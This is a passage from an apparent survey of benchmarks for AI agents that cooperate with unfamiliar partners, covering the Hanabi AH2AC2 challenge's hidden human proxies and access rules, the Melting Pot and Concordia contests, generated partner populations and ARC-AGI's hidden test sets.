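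In the 2022 study, Hu and colleagues trained a best response to a clone, and it scored higher with the clone than with people. It averaged 23.19 with the clone, 21.21 in repeated games with experts, and 16.73 with the 56 volunteers. The low score with volunteers partly reflects their skill, since human experts averaged only 14.54 with the same group. The clone was also trained on games from a different website, where the average score was 15.88, and had no further training by self-play. The AH2AC2 proxies may be better stand-ins, but nobody has measured how far scores with them differ from scores with people.

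Human proxies may fail to learn rare conventions. Fukushima and Puphal trained a plain clone on 1,700 of the two-player games that Dizdarević and colleagues released, and tested it with a level-5 OBL partner. The clone handled the common colour-hint convention about as well as OBL did. But when it played a card straight after a colour hint about a different card, it did no better than the literal odds, whereas people beat those odds by 61 percentage points. The OBL partner rarely takes part in such plays, which may explain some of the difference. The hosted proxies learned from far more games, and Fukushima and Puphal found that clones of an OBL agent copied it more faithfully when trained on more data. They did not test the hosted proxies, so it is unknown whether those proxies can handle a finesse.

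Different stand-ins for H-Group players can also give very different results. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026), level-4 OBL averages 19.70 with the two-player AH2AC2 proxies but only 5.19 with a hand-written bot that follows the basic H-Group conventions. The bot may be less forgiving than people, or the proxies more forgiving. Games with people would help settle which is the better substitute.

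To be useful for a benchmark, a proxy must rank agents roughly as people would, but it doesn't have to match people in every respect. A study could test the ranking by having several agents of different quality play with the proxies and, separately, with H-Group players.

### What the researchers released

Dizdarević and colleagues released 3,079 games, about 2% of the number they had collected. They kept the rest, along with the proxies themselves.

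| Material | Two players | Three players | Released? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games for training | 1,000 | 1,000 | Yes |
| Games for validation | 858 | 221 | Yes |
| Games for the final test | 858 | 221 | No |
| Full collection | 101,096 | 46,525 | No |
| Human proxies | 2 | 2 | No, but entrants can play with them through an API |

Developers use the validation games to compare versions of an agent before the final test. The test games are for an optional second part of the challenge, in which agents predict what a person did next. The researchers published the code and weights of their baseline agents, and the network sizes and training settings of the proxies. Anyone with the full collection could therefore train proxies very similar to the hosted ones.

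They released so little to stop entrants from overfitting to the proxies and to encourage methods that learn from small amounts of human data, since most real tasks have no archive of 100,000 recorded games. But the secrecy is only partial, because game logs on hanab.live are public. Fukushima and Puphal built their own collection from them, and none of their games matched the released two-player games. A determined entrant could probably gather a much larger set.

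### The first scores

Dizdarević and colleagues tested several existing methods as baselines for later entrants. BR-BC, which the Overcooked experiments also used, trains a best response to a behavioural clone. Other-Play is designed to prevent agents from settling on arbitrary conventions. Fictitious co-play trains an agent to cooperate with a varied population, here 36 self-play agents, each at four stages of training. They also applied their own HDR-IPPO method to the released games, and tested DeepSeek-R1, a language model with no special training in Hanabi.

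| Method | Uses the released human games? | Average with two players | Average with three players |
|---|---|---|---|
| OBL, level 4 | No | 21.04 | Not tested |
| BR-BC | Yes | 19.41 | 11.89 |
| Fictitious co-play | No | 14.01 | 11.55 |
| Other-Play | No | 13.91 | 12.87 |
| HDR-IPPO | Yes | 12.76 | 14.03 |
| Self-play | No | 10.16 | 6.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1, given H-Group conventions | No | 9.91 | 14.62 |
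| DeepSeek-R1 | No | 5.43 | 14.38 |
| Behavioural cloning | Yes | 2.12 | 3.31 |
| *For comparison: the human proxies together* | *Full collection* | *22.76* | *20.86* |

OBL had the best two-player score without using any human data. Fukushima and Puphal's measurements suggest why. People and higher-level OBL agents both treat a colour hint as a signal to play the card, and those plays succeed about equally often for both. OBL rarely uses the finesse, but a partner can play most turns without it. The researchers had no trained OBL agent for three players, so its absence from the three-player column is not evidence of how well it would do.

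HDR-IPPO's results show the value of more data. With 1,000 training games, its agent averaged 12.76 when paired with the two-player proxies. The proxies, which were trained with the same method on the full collection, average 22.76 when paired with each other.

DeepSeek-R1 played only 100 games in each setting, against 1,000 for the other methods, so its three-player lead of about half a point over HDR-IPPO could easily be luck. With two players and the conventions, its median score was zero and its average was 9.91, so it scored nothing in at least half its games and must have averaged about 20 in the rest. Its main problem was therefore losing all its lives, not slow progress. The instructions may have made this worse. The three-player version printed by Dizdarević and colleagues gives the team three hint tokens and eight lives instead of eight hint tokens and three lives, although it also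 warns that losing "all three" lives ends the game. These scores are now mainly of historical interest, since Chirra and colleagues have reported higher ones with newer methods.

The optional prediction test shows that playing well with human-like partners is different from playing like a person. It uses cross-entropy loss, which is low when an agent gives a high probability to the moves people made. Of the agents limited to the released games, the plain two-player clone had the best loss, 0.86, but the worst score with the proxies. BR-BC had the second-best score, but its loss was 10.82 because it gave almost no probability to many moves that people chose.

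### What the private games are worth

Dizdarević and colleagues also trained BR-BC*, a version of BR-BC that no ordinary entrant could have built because it is a best response to a clone trained on the full private collection. They tested it with the same hosted proxies.

| | BR-BC, released games | BR-BC*, full collection | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two players | 19.41 | 22.59 | 3.18 |
| Three players | 11.89 | 18.80 | 6.91 |

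Over 1,000 games, these differences are too large to be due to the luck of the cards. They are an estimate of how much the withheld human data would help a developer who uses this method. With two players, BR-BC* beat the best available method, OBL, by only 1.55 points. OBL needs no human data, so an entrant could recover about half of BR-BC's disadvantage by switching to it. With three players, BR-BC* finished more than four points ahead of every other agent tested, so the data may help more there.

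The same differences don't measure the gain from training against the hidden partner, because BR-BC* never trained with the hosted proxies. It trained with a clone, before reinforcement learning had changed how that clone played. The clone and the proxies learned from the same games, so BR-BC* probably learned some habits peculiar to the proxies as well as more about how people play. The scores don't show how much each contributed to its lead over BR-BC. A similar lead with real H-Group players would mean that most of the advantage came from learning how people play, while a smaller lead would mean that some of it came from fitting the proxies.

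Measuring how much access to the proxies helps would require an agent trained directly with them, like the gold-standard agent in Overcooked, but Dizdarević and colleagues report no such agent. It might well score higher than the two-player proxies' average of 22.76 when paired with each other, since a best response can do better with a partner than the partner does with itself. In the 2022 study, the clone averaged 19.72 with itself and 23.19 with its best response. The AH2AC2 proxies make fewer mistakes than that clone did, so they probably leave less room for improvement.

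## The Hanabi challenge's access rules and what they protect

Dizdarević and colleagues keep their human proxies on a server, but every game an entrant plays with them reveals something about how the proxies behave. So the access rules must allow enough games for a reliable score but too few for entrants to learn the proxies' habits.

### From registration to leaderboard

An entrant first registers a planned experiment on the challenge's website. According to the *Evaluation* page of AH2AC2's official documentation, the organisers check that the registration is complete and follows the challenge's guidelines. If they approve it, they send the entrant two API keys, codes that identify the entrant to the server.

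With the test key, entrants can play unlimited games with partners that move at random. These games let entrants check that their program communicates correctly with the server, without learning anything about the proxies.

The evaluation key is for official games with the proxies. The agent runs on the entrant's own computer. According to AH2AC2's *Evaluation API Guide*, the server sends the agent only its own view of the game, a list of legal moves and the current score. The server also sets the number of players and the agent's seat. Entrants don't learn which proxy they are playing with. Each game's description in the connection code printed in AH2AC2's *Evaluation Environment* contains only an ID number, the number of players, the entrant's seats and whether the game is a test.

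A full evaluation consists of 1,000 two-player games and 1,000 three-player games, spread evenly over the possible seatings. In some three-player games, the entrant's agent controls two seats and a proxy controls the third.

After these games, entrants can take the optional prediction test on the unreleased human games. The test always continues from the move the person actually made, so a wrong prediction doesn't affect later ones. A public leaderboard lists each agent's mean and median score and its prediction loss.

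### What the rules leave open

It is unclear how many official runs an entrant gets. Dizdarević and colleagues write that the key is for "a one-time evaluation run, strictly limited to 1,000 games". In the documentation, the organisers write that the key has "a limited number of uses", and in AH2AC2's *Evaluation Usage Example* they mention "limited official evaluation attempts". These statements agree if each game counts as a use, but if a use is a whole run, some entrants may get more than one run.

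Allowing each team only one run keeps it from benefiting from what it learns about the proxies during that run. If a team had two runs, it could record how the proxies play in the first, build an agent to suit them and submit that agent in the second.

Neither the paper nor the documentation lists the registration form's questions or says whether outsiders can read the answers. The organisers write that registration "helps us understand your approach and plan accordingly", so its purpose sounds partly administrative. Dizdarević and colleagues call pre-registration the gold standard for empirical research, but readers need to see an entrant's plan to check whether the entrant followed it.

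Because the agent runs on the entrant's computer, the organisers receive only its moves. They can't tell whether the moves come from the registered agent, a modified version or a person. The organisers' sample program starts each game with a fresh copy of the agent, but an entrant could keep records between games and let the agent learn from them, so by the last few hundred games it would be playing with partners it had already studied.

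Entrants can also see their scores as they play. Results appear on the leaderboard once all the games are complete, so an entrant who is doing badly might be able to keep the result private by stopping early. A public list of registrations would at least show that a result was missing.

### What one run reveals

The open two-player games last about 65 moves on average, and each player makes half of them. A run of 1,000 two-player games would therefore show an entrant about 33,000 proxy moves, or about 16,000 from each of the two proxies if they play equally often. An entrant whose agent plays badly would see fewer, because its games would end early.

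| Material | Games | Approximate number of moves |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy moves in one two-player run | 1,000 | 33,000 |
| Human moves in the open two-player training games | 1,000 | 65,000 |
| Human moves in all the open two-player games | 1,858 | 122,000 |
| Human moves in the full two-player collection | 101,096 | 6.6 million |

This is far too little for an agent to learn by trial and error with the proxies. The more realistic threat is that an entrant could clone the proxies from the recorded moves, then train an agent with the clones for as long as necessary.

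Training a clone to imitate human players takes more data than one run provides. Dizdarević and colleagues' two-player clones correctly predicted 46% of human moves when trained on the 1,000 open games, and 67% when trained on the full collection. The clone trained on the open games also played very badly with the proxies, even though it had learned from twice as many moves as one run would provide.

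A proxy should be easier to copy than human players because it is a single network with fixed weights. The open games come from many people, who may choose different moves in the same position. If the proxy always makes its most probable move, each recorded move shows exactly what it will do whenever the same history recurs. If it samples moves from its probabilities, the record will be noisier, but the probabilities will stay the same.

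An entrant could also start with a clone of human play and adjust it using the recorded proxy moves. The proxies began as clones of human players too, so the entrant's clone would only have to learn how the proxies differ from it, which might take much less data than learning Hanabi from scratch.

One obstacle is that a proxy's moves depend on the entrant's cards, which the proxy can see and the entrant can't. But players see each card when someone plays or discards it, so after the game the entrant could work out most of what the proxy had seen.

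The recorded moves would also be more useful than one would expect from their number, because they come from situations that the entrant's own agent creates. Such situations may be rare in the open games, which are unusually successful. Fukushima and Puphal note that no game in the two-player set has a score below 13.

The organisers could measure the risk by training a clone of their proxies on 1,000 recorded games, training a best response to that clone, and testing the best response with the real proxies. If it scored much higher than a best response to a clone trained on the open human games, 1,000 games would be too many.

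The prediction test reveals more hidden material. To predict each move, an agent needs the moves that came before it, so an entrant who saves them could reconstruct much of the test set. The 858 two-player test games contain about 56,000 human moves if they are as long as the open ones. The saved moves wouldn't affect the entrant's current score with the proxies, because the prediction test comes after those games, but they could help with a later entry.

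### Extra accounts and shared results

Each additional registration would give a team about 33,000 more two-player proxy moves, so thirty registrations would provide about a million. The organisers might catch someone using several names during their review, but they describe checking for completeness and compliance with the guidelines. Honest teams could also gain more data on the proxies by pooling their records. If one team published its game logs, every later entrant could study the proxies before playing an official game.

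Entrants can also learn from the leaderboard. When the two-player proxies play with copies of themselves, their average score over 5,000 games has a standard error of 0.03, which implies about 0.07 over 1,000 games. For agents whose scores vary about as much, a difference of 0.2 points on the leaderboard would probably be real. Later teams can use such differences to decide which methods to build on. Limiting each entrant to a single run slows this process but doesn't prevent it.

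### Programs written from the conventions

In November 2026, Chirra and colleagues published scores for a new kind of Hanabi agent, a program written by a language model, playing with "AH2AC2 bots". Each model worked in a harness, software that let it edit files and run code. OpenAI's models used Codex and Anthropic's used Claude Code, each company's own harness.

The researchers gave each model the rules, a template and up to two hours to write a program that would play well with independently written partners. The model could test its drafts only in self-play and had no internet access. It had to log the reason for each change, the test results and why it kept or rejected the change. The finished program played without further help from the model.

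Chirra and colleagues repeated this six times for each model, with differently worded instructions, and averaged the scores of all six programs instead of reporting the best. They also ran a version in which they gave the models a written guide, with worked examples, to the most basic H-Group conventions (Level 1).

The programs played less well with copies of themselves than the best neural networks did. The researchers suspect that it is hard to write code that keeps track of everything a long game implies about the hidden cards. To combine the strengths of both, they trained neural networks by self-play while encouraging them to choose the same moves as a program written from the conventions. These hybrid agents minimise the following loss:

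L_hybrid(θ) = L_SP(θ) + λ · L_CE(θ)

L_CE(θ) = −E[log π_θ(a_code|τ)]

Here θ and τ are again the network's weights and the player's history, and a_code is the move the program would make. L_SP is the self-play part. L_CE is large when the network gives the program's move a low probability, and λ, set to 0.2, is the weight on L_CE. The AH2AC2 proxies had a similar penalty for departing from a clone of human play. The hybrids instead stay close to a program written from a text, so they need no recorded games.

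### Two sets of partners, two rankings

Chirra and colleagues also tested their agents with the Will-Hanabi bot, a program from the Hanabi community whose code is public. They set it to follow the Level 1 conventions. The bot is a competent player, averaging 21.05 points with a copy of itself. The table gives average two-player scores. "High-entropy self-play" is self-play training that also rewards the agent for keeping its choices varied.

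| Agent | With agents from separate runs of the same method | With the AH2AC2 bots | With the Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-entropy self-play | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| OBL, level 4 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| OBL, level 6 | 24.32 | 14.92 | 5.56 |
| GPT-6 Astra's programs | 19.43 | 17.02 | 12.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra's programs, given the conventions | 21.11 | 17.87 | 19.98 |
| Claude Fable 5.1's programs | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
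| Claude Fable 5.1's programs, given the conventions | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Hybrid based on GPT-6 Astra's programs | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |
| Hybrid based on Claude Fable 5.1's programs | 23.98 | 20.98 | 21.69 |

Level-4 OBL beats GPT-6 Astra's convention-based programs by almost two points when paired with the AH2AC2 bots, but trails them by almost 15 when paired with the Will-Hanabi bot. A developer choosing between these agents would therefore pick a different one depending on the benchmark.

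OBL's score with the AH2AC2 bots can't come from training with them, because OBL learns without human data or outside partners. Its way of playing happens to suit these bots better. The level-6 version, which also uses a different learning algorithm, plays just as well with separately trained copies of itself but scores almost five points lower with the AH2AC2 bots.

The Will-Hanabi scores depend on the choice of partner too. The conventions describe how this bot plays, and all four of the strongest models wrote programs that scored much higher with it when they were given the conventions. With the AH2AC2 bots, the conventions helped two of those models and hurt the other two, including Claude Fable 5.1, whose drop of 1.17 points could be chance. One possible reason for the mixed results is that these bots learned from games on hanab.live, where players also use more advanced techniques than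 the Level 1 guide covers.

Language models may know the conventions even without the guide. Chirra and colleagues quizzed four models about Level 1, and the models earned between 83% and 89% of the points for recalling the rules and between 42% and 75% for applying them to examples. This prior knowledge may be why Claude Fable 5.1's programs did much better than OBL with the Will-Hanabi bot even without written conventions.

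The hybrids had the highest scores with both sets of partners, which is better evidence of general skill than a high score with only one. Paired with the Will-Hanabi bot, they outscored two of those bots playing together. Because an average score doesn't show whether agents use a particular convention, the researchers also counted finesses in three-player games. GPT-6 Astra's programs started a finesse in 43% of the situations where one was available with the guide, and in less than 1% without it. The hybrid based on them did so in 59%, about as often as the Will-Hanabi bot.

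### Which bots did they use?

The numbers in the 2026 paper don't match the rules or scores published in 2025. Chirra and colleagues report results for 112 trained policies and programs playing with the AH2AC2 bots, using 1,024 games for each combination of agent, bot and seat. A single combination exceeds the 1,000-game limit. If every agent played with both bots from both seats, the total would be about 459,000 games. An entrant with that much access could record around 15 million proxy moves, more than twice the number of human moves in the full two-player collection.

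Chirra and colleagues also report that the bots average 23.80 when paired with copies of themselves, whereas Dizdarević and colleagues reported 22.55 and 22.97 for the two hosted proxies. Level-4 OBL's score instead fell from 21.04 in 2025 to 19.70, although the newer figure is an average of four trained agents.

Chirra and colleagues cite the 2025 challenge as the source of the bots in their tests, but they don't explain how they got access to the bots or whether these are the proxies on the challenge's server. Jakob Foerster is an author of both their paper and the challenge paper, and their paper thanks three other people who worked on the challenge. This overlap doesn't establish what kind of access the researchers had, or that they broke any rule. They report that they developed their programs using only self-play.

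Putting the two sets of scores in one ranking would be a mistake until someone explains the differences. For example, the better hybrid's 21.75 is 0.71 points above OBL's 2025 score but 2.05 points above OBL's score in the new tests. Comparisons within each paper are more reliable because each group tested its agents with the same bots.

### What a hosted partner costs

The people who run a hidden partner can always play with it more than anyone else. Dizdarević and colleagues needed this access to check their proxies, and in some experiments they played 15,000 games for each seating. They also put DeepSeek-R1 on the initial leaderboard after only 100 games per setting, which they noted in the paper. An outside team whose results appear only after a full run would have to pay for all the games. In the two-player part alone, a language model that chooses every move itself would make about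 33,000 decisions.

Unlimited access also makes it easy for hosts to overfit unintentionally. Dizdarević and colleagues avoided one form of this when they trained several versions of a baseline by picking the one that best predicted moves in the open validation games, not the one that scored highest with the proxies. They also marked BR-BC*, which used the private games, as exempt from the challenge's limits. Hosts could go further by publishing how many games with the hidden partners they used to produce each score, and by allowing outside teams the same number.

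A limit on runs also makes it harder to judge a training method, because agents trained by the same method can score very differently. The six programs that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote without the conventions averaged 15.53 points with the AH2AC2 bots, with a standard error of 2.25, which implies that individual programs typically differed from the average by about 5.5 points. An entrant who could test only one of them might get a score far above or below the method's usual score, and playing more games with that program wouldn't help. A host could divide the 1,000 games among several registered agents trained by the same method and publish their average score.

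Official games also require a live connection to the server. The organisers recommend running fewer than six games at once, because more connections increase the risk of "unwanted disconnects". If a game doesn't close properly, the entrant's program gets an error when it requests the next one. If the server has a fault, the entrant receives only the error message through the connection code and can't inspect the server to find the cause.

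The practice games won't reveal every problem either. A partner that moves at random will usually lose the team's three lives quickly, so an entrant may not discover a bug that affects only long games until the official run. Entrants can reduce this risk by practising with a clone they train on the open human games.

Even when everything works, a low score can be hard to explain. The entrant can review the moves but can't replay a game from the same position with a different hint to see how the proxy would have responded. Such replays would help a developer fix a misunderstanding, but they would also make the proxy much easier to copy, so the host can't offer them freely.

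Outsiders also can't check old results themselves. If the proxies were public, anyone could have the proxies play with copies of themselves and check whether they average 22.97 or 23.80. If the server closes, or the organisers change the proxies without keeping the old versions, even new entrants won't be able to repeat the earlier tests. The organisers could solve much of this by numbering each version of the proxies and releasing it once they have replaced it.

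## Melting Pot and Concordia: contests with unfamiliar co-players

AH2AC2 tests agents with a handful of hidden proxies in one card game. Melting Pot, a test suite that DeepMind released in 2021, covers far more games and kinds of partner. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes an expanded version with more than 50 games and 250 test scenarios. In most of them, the players' interests only partly overlap, so an agent must judge when to cooperate as well as how.

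### Altruists and free riders

In each scenario, the agents under test (the focal population) play a familiar game (the substrate) with unfamiliar, ready-made bots (the background population).

Focal agents outnumber the bots in resident mode and are outnumbered by them in visitor mode. Leibo and colleagues explain the need for both modes with the example of a self-driving car company that doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic.

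In Clean Up, one of the games, seven players each earn a point for every apple they eat. Apples grow more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier, and eventually stop growing. To clean the river, a player has to leave the orchard, so everyone would rather eat while someone else cleans.

In one visitor scenario, three focal agents join four altruistic bots that spend much of their time cleaning, whatever the others do, so the focal agents should just eat apples. In one resident scenario, four focal agents play with three bots that never clean. The focal agents have to do all the cleaning, preferably together, so that apples grow faster than the free riders can eat them. An agent that always eats would be ideal in the first scenario but fail badly in the second, so an agent has to notice what the other players are doing to do well in both.

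The raw score is the average reward of the m focal players, called the per-capita return. The bots' rewards don't count.

R̄ = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_m) / m

Because rewards differ greatly between games, Leibo and colleagues rescale this average:

score = (R̄ − R_worst) / (R_best − R_worst)

R_worst is usually the return of an agent that moves at random. R_best is usually the return of an "exploiter", an agent the researchers trained directly on the test scenario. Suppose the three visitors eat 60, 90 and 120 apples, an average of 90. If random agents average 10 and exploiters 170, the visitors score 0.5.

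The exploiter, like the gold-standard agent in Overcooked, is meant to show roughly how well an agent could do, but it is less reliable. Agapiou and colleagues list more than a dozen scenarios in which an exploiter did no better than random play, including the one with free riders in Clean Up. Exploiters optimized only for their own reward, which works badly in a game that needs cooperation. Rescaled scores in such scenarios can overstate how well an agent did.

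Playing with the bots revealed weaknesses that had not appeared in training. In two coordination games, Leibo and colleagues found that some agents trained to maximise the group's reward did about as well in training as self-interested agents, but scored closer to random play in the test scenarios. They had learned only to cooperate, so uncooperative bots could exploit them.

### Bots that anyone could download

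Melting Pot is open source, and its test bots were not secret. In *Melting Pot Testing*, a question posted on the project's GitHub page in October 2021, LukasSchaefer noted that the download included some trained agent models. By 2023, contest organisers were giving entrants the code and details of the bots for 22 scenarios.

Only a rule stopped developers from training with these bots. Agapiou and colleagues allow any training method but count training on the test scenarios as cheating. Breaking the rule would take little technical skill, since the researchers made their own exploiters by running an ordinary training algorithm on a test scenario. Unless developers publish their training code, readers of a score have to trust that they followed the rule.

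### The 2023 contest

For a contest at NeurIPS 2023, a major machine-learning conference, the organisers made 51 new scenarios in four of the games and kept them hidden. Entrants could use the 22 public scenarios for any purpose, including training. At least 11 of the public scenarios, in Clean Up and a berry-planting game called Allelopathic Harvest, had been test scenarios in Melting Pot 2.0. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the contest had three phases.

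| | Development | Practice | Final evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | 22 public | 12 hidden | 51 hidden |
| Submissions per team | 2 a day | 2 a day for 10 days | Up to 3 earlier submissions, best one counts |
| Games per scenario | 4 | 20 | 80 |
| Teams taking part | 73 | 23 | 23 |
| Teams above the best baseline | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The organisers ran every submission on the contest's own servers, so they had the program itself, unlike AH2AC2's organisers. AIcrowd's *MeltingPot Challenge 2023 Official Rules* (2023) also required teams in the final to share their source code privately and describe their method. The rules banned extra accounts and allowed the organisers to disqualify teams with nearly identical entries.

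The final scenarios were only partly hidden, though. AIcrowd (2023), which hosted the contest, had told entrants that the practice scenarios would resemble the final ones. According to Trivedi and colleagues, the 12 practice scenarios were drawn from the final 51. A team could therefore use its 20 practice submissions to test its agents on almost a quarter of the final scenarios, adjusting them after each score.

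It is unclear how much scores fell between the public and hidden scenarios, because Trivedi and colleagues report how many teams beat the best baseline in each phase, but not each team's scores or whether the same eight teams beat it both times. The steady count suggests that the leading entries didn't collapse against new bots. However, the organisers found the final scenarios more like the public ones than they had expected, so the contest was a mild test of generalisation.

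The final used 80 games per scenario instead of 4, which reduced the role of luck by making the random error in an average score about 4.5 times smaller. A team that chose the best of dozens of submissions by development score might have chosen a lucky one, but most of that luck would disappear in the final.

### Agents that recognised their own copies

The winning team, Marlshmallows, wrote rules by hand for each game instead of training an agent. In Territory: Rooms, where players claim walls by painting them with a beam, its agents began with a fixed sequence of turns and shots. *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* explains that the agents treated any neighbour that did anything else as a bot, avoiding its line of fire and trying to shoot it.

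This opening is a private convention, like the ones that develop in self-play. It worked even though the bots were hidden, because the agents only had to recognise their own copies, which are the majority in every resident scenario. To prevent this, the organisers would have had to change who played together or how they scored the games.

Trivedi and colleagues describe similar behaviour in other games and teams. In one Clean Up scenario, focal agents lined up to identify each other, prompted a bot to start cleaning, then left to eat apples. In Territory: Rooms, two focal agents eliminated the only bot and shared its territory. High-scoring teams often left the bots with low rewards. This did not lower the teams' scores, because only focal rewards counted.

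The top two teams also did very well in some games and very badly in others. The organisers concluded that they should have ranked teams on each game separately, measured the effect on everyone's welfare, and made the final scenarios more varied.

Training with the public bots doesn't seem to have been decisive. One of the top six teams, MeltingTeam, tried it, found that it slowed training without helping much, and left it out of its final entry. The team blamed the slowdown on problems with its own implementation, so a better implementation might have helped more.

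### Did high scores reflect cooperation?

In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the final results to identify the entries' abilities. All five researchers had also worked on the contest report. The organisers had labelled each scenario with the social demands it made, such as reciprocity or following a convention. The researchers kept seven of the 16 labels, dropping duplicates and any that were not associated with lower scores.

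They then fitted a separate statistical model to each entry. The model estimates an ability θⱼ for each demand j, and a "base chance" ρ that applies when a demand is absent. An entry's expected score in a scenario is the product of seven factors:

Λ = λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λ₇

Here λⱼ is θⱼ if the scenario makes demand j, and ρ if it doesn't. For example, take an entry with a base chance of 0.95 and a reciprocity ability of 0.6. In a scenario with none of the seven demands, its expected score is 0.95⁷, or about 0.70. If the scenario requires only reciprocity, the expected score is 0.95⁶ × 0.6, or about 0.44.

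High-scoring entries had higher base chances but were not consistently better at meeting social demands. Some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocating, following conventions and dealing with newcomers. Tešić and colleagues suggest that some leading teams may have gained their advantage in scenarios where cooperation brought little benefit.

The base chances are weaker evidence for this than they seem. Because ρ enters the product once for every absent demand, almost any entry with a high average score will have a high base chance, whether or not it cooperates well. The lack of a consistent link between scores and abilities is stronger evidence, but the ability estimates are uncertain too. Some demands appear in only a few scenarios, and the model doesn't account for differences between the four games. An entry with good rules for Clean Up and poor ones for another game could appear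 to have a social strength or weakness that came from the game.

The organisers' videos and the bots' low rewards support the same conclusion as the reanalysis, and don't depend on its model. Together they make a good case that the ranking rewarded something other than cooperation with unfamiliar co-players, even though those co-players were hidden.

### The Concordia contest

The following year, many of the same organisers ran a contest for language-model agents. It used Concordia, a text-based simulator in which a "game master" program reads what each agent tries to do and decides what happens. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports that 197 people took part and 25 teams submitted agents.

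The contest had five settings. In one, friends tried to agree on a pub, although some preferred different pubs and one pub might be closed. In another, workers decided whether to join a strike that would raise everyone's wages but cost each striker a day's pay. The other three involved an alliance between villages, bargaining over fruit, and a reality show built from classic dilemmas.

Every agent ran on the same language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so no team could win by paying for a stronger one. Teams submitted only the code around the model, which handled tasks such as memory, calculation and choosing what to include in each prompt. The scores therefore reflect agents built on a small model from 2024, which is far weaker than current models.

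During development, teams got scores on public scenarios. The final used 14 hidden scenarios. These kept the same five settings but varied the time, place and number of players, and introduced new background characters. A low score in the final could therefore come from an unfamiliar situation as well as unfamiliar partners.

The best entries then played with each other. Smith and colleagues report five such entries in one place and six in another. Nobody could have trained with this exact group, because the entries didn't exist until teams submitted them. To compare a later agent fairly, though, the organisers must keep the old entries and run them again.

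The average score was 0.426 on a scale from the lowest to the highest score theoretically possible in each scenario. Results varied widely, and in one scenario agents averaged almost 0.9. Only five agents clearly beat the organisers' baseline, a simple "rational agent".

Before the contest began, the organisers also labelled each scenario with the skills they thought it would need, so the results couldn't influence the labels. Scores were between 10 and 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. With only 14 scenarios, it is difficult to separate the effect of a skill from the effects of other features of the scenarios that needed it.

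The average of 0.426 doesn't show how well agents generalised, because there is no development score to compare it with. The evidence for a gap between development and evaluation scores comes from several participants, who told the organisers their agents had scored "markedly higher" during development. Smith and colleagues say this may indicate overfitting to the public scenarios.

The hidden scenarios may also have been harder. The development characters were generally willing to cooperate, while some in the final were not. To separate this effect from overfitting, the organisers could compare each entry's drop in score with that of a baseline agent that nobody had tuned on the public scenarios. If the baseline fell from 0.55 to 0.45 and an entry fell from 0.70 to 0.45, harder scenarios could explain 0.10 of the entry's drop, and overfitting might explain the other 0.15.

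### Publishing a recipe for partners

A host can publish a method for making as many partners as anyone needs, instead of hiding particular ones. Melting Pot's designers already had one. They decided how each partner bot should behave, trained it with rewards for events such as cleaning a river, and rejected it if it didn't behave as intended. For more complex bots, they added short scripts that switched between trained behaviours.

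ZSC-Eval, the toolkit by Wang and colleagues, makes this more systematic. It first trains many candidate partners with rewards that give each one different preferences, such as for handling onions or delivering soup in Overcooked. It then selects partners that need different best responses. If the same agent is the ideal teammate for two partners, the second adds little to the test, even though the two may move around the kitchen quite differently.

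ZSC-Eval compares an agent's score with each partner to the score of an approximate best response to that partner. If the agent earns 60 points with a partner whose best response earns 80, it scores 75%. This keeps a good agent from being rated poorly because its partner is clumsy. Wang and colleagues found that their generated partners behaved in more varied ways than those in earlier evaluations.

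Outsiders can repeat a test without a server or a limit on games if the recipe for generating partners is published. Developers can train with the recipe too, but if it produces enough variety, they can't succeed by memorising one partner's habits.

The main objection is that a varied group of partners may not resemble the ones an agent will meet. Suppose a recipe produces ten conventions equally often, while people use only two of them, A and B. One agent checks for all ten, which takes so long that it scores only 0.7 with every partner. Another checks only for A and B, scores 0.9 with partners who use either, and scores 0 with the rest.

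| Agent | With generated partners | With people |
|---|---|---|
| Checks for all ten conventions | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Checks only for A and B | 0.18 | 0.90 |

The benchmark scores the first agent much higher, although people would do better with the second. The host could fix the ranking by giving A and B more weight, but would need to know how people play. Human proxies are one way to build that knowledge into a test. Wang and colleagues instead add results from games with people to those from games with generated partners.

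Weighting can't help if the recipe never produces an important kind of partner, such as one that learns during a game. People do learn this way, as some of Carroll and colleagues' participants seem to have done when they worked around an agent's habits. Partners with fixed policies may respond to what an agent does, but they can't gradually develop a new way of playing with it.

A host can publish its method for generating partners and still keep the partners themselves secret by generating them after entries close. Developers would know what kinds of partner to expect but couldn't fit their agents to the particular ones in the test. The host could publish those partners afterwards and generate others for the next round. Scores would vary somewhat with each set of partners, so the host would need to use enough partners to keep that variation small or retest older agents with each new set.

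## ARC-AGI: games kept out of public view

Melting Pot's contest used public games and hidden co-players, but organisers can hide the games too. The General Video Game AI (GVGAI) competition, first held in 2014, gave entrants ten simple arcade-style games to practise on. While the contest was open, a server scored their programs on ten hidden games, and their scores on another ten decided the final ranking. A 2020 contest based on Procgen, OpenAI's suite of 16 games with randomly generated levels, added four games that entrants never saw. Because a trained agent is specific to its game, entrants submitted their training code and the organisers ran it on the hidden games.

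ARC-AGI, a series of three benchmarks, tests whether an AI system can work out rules it has not met before. The AI researcher François Chollet released the first in 2019, and the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, now runs the series. In each task of the first two, the system is given a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The third uses games without instructions.

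### From one hidden set to two

The first ARC-AGI had a private set of 100 puzzles, which several contests reused. In their technical report on ARC Prize 2024, Chollet and his fellow organisers say entrants had received about 10,000 scores on those puzzles. The puzzles stayed secret, but feedback from that many scores created a substantial risk of adaptive overfitting.

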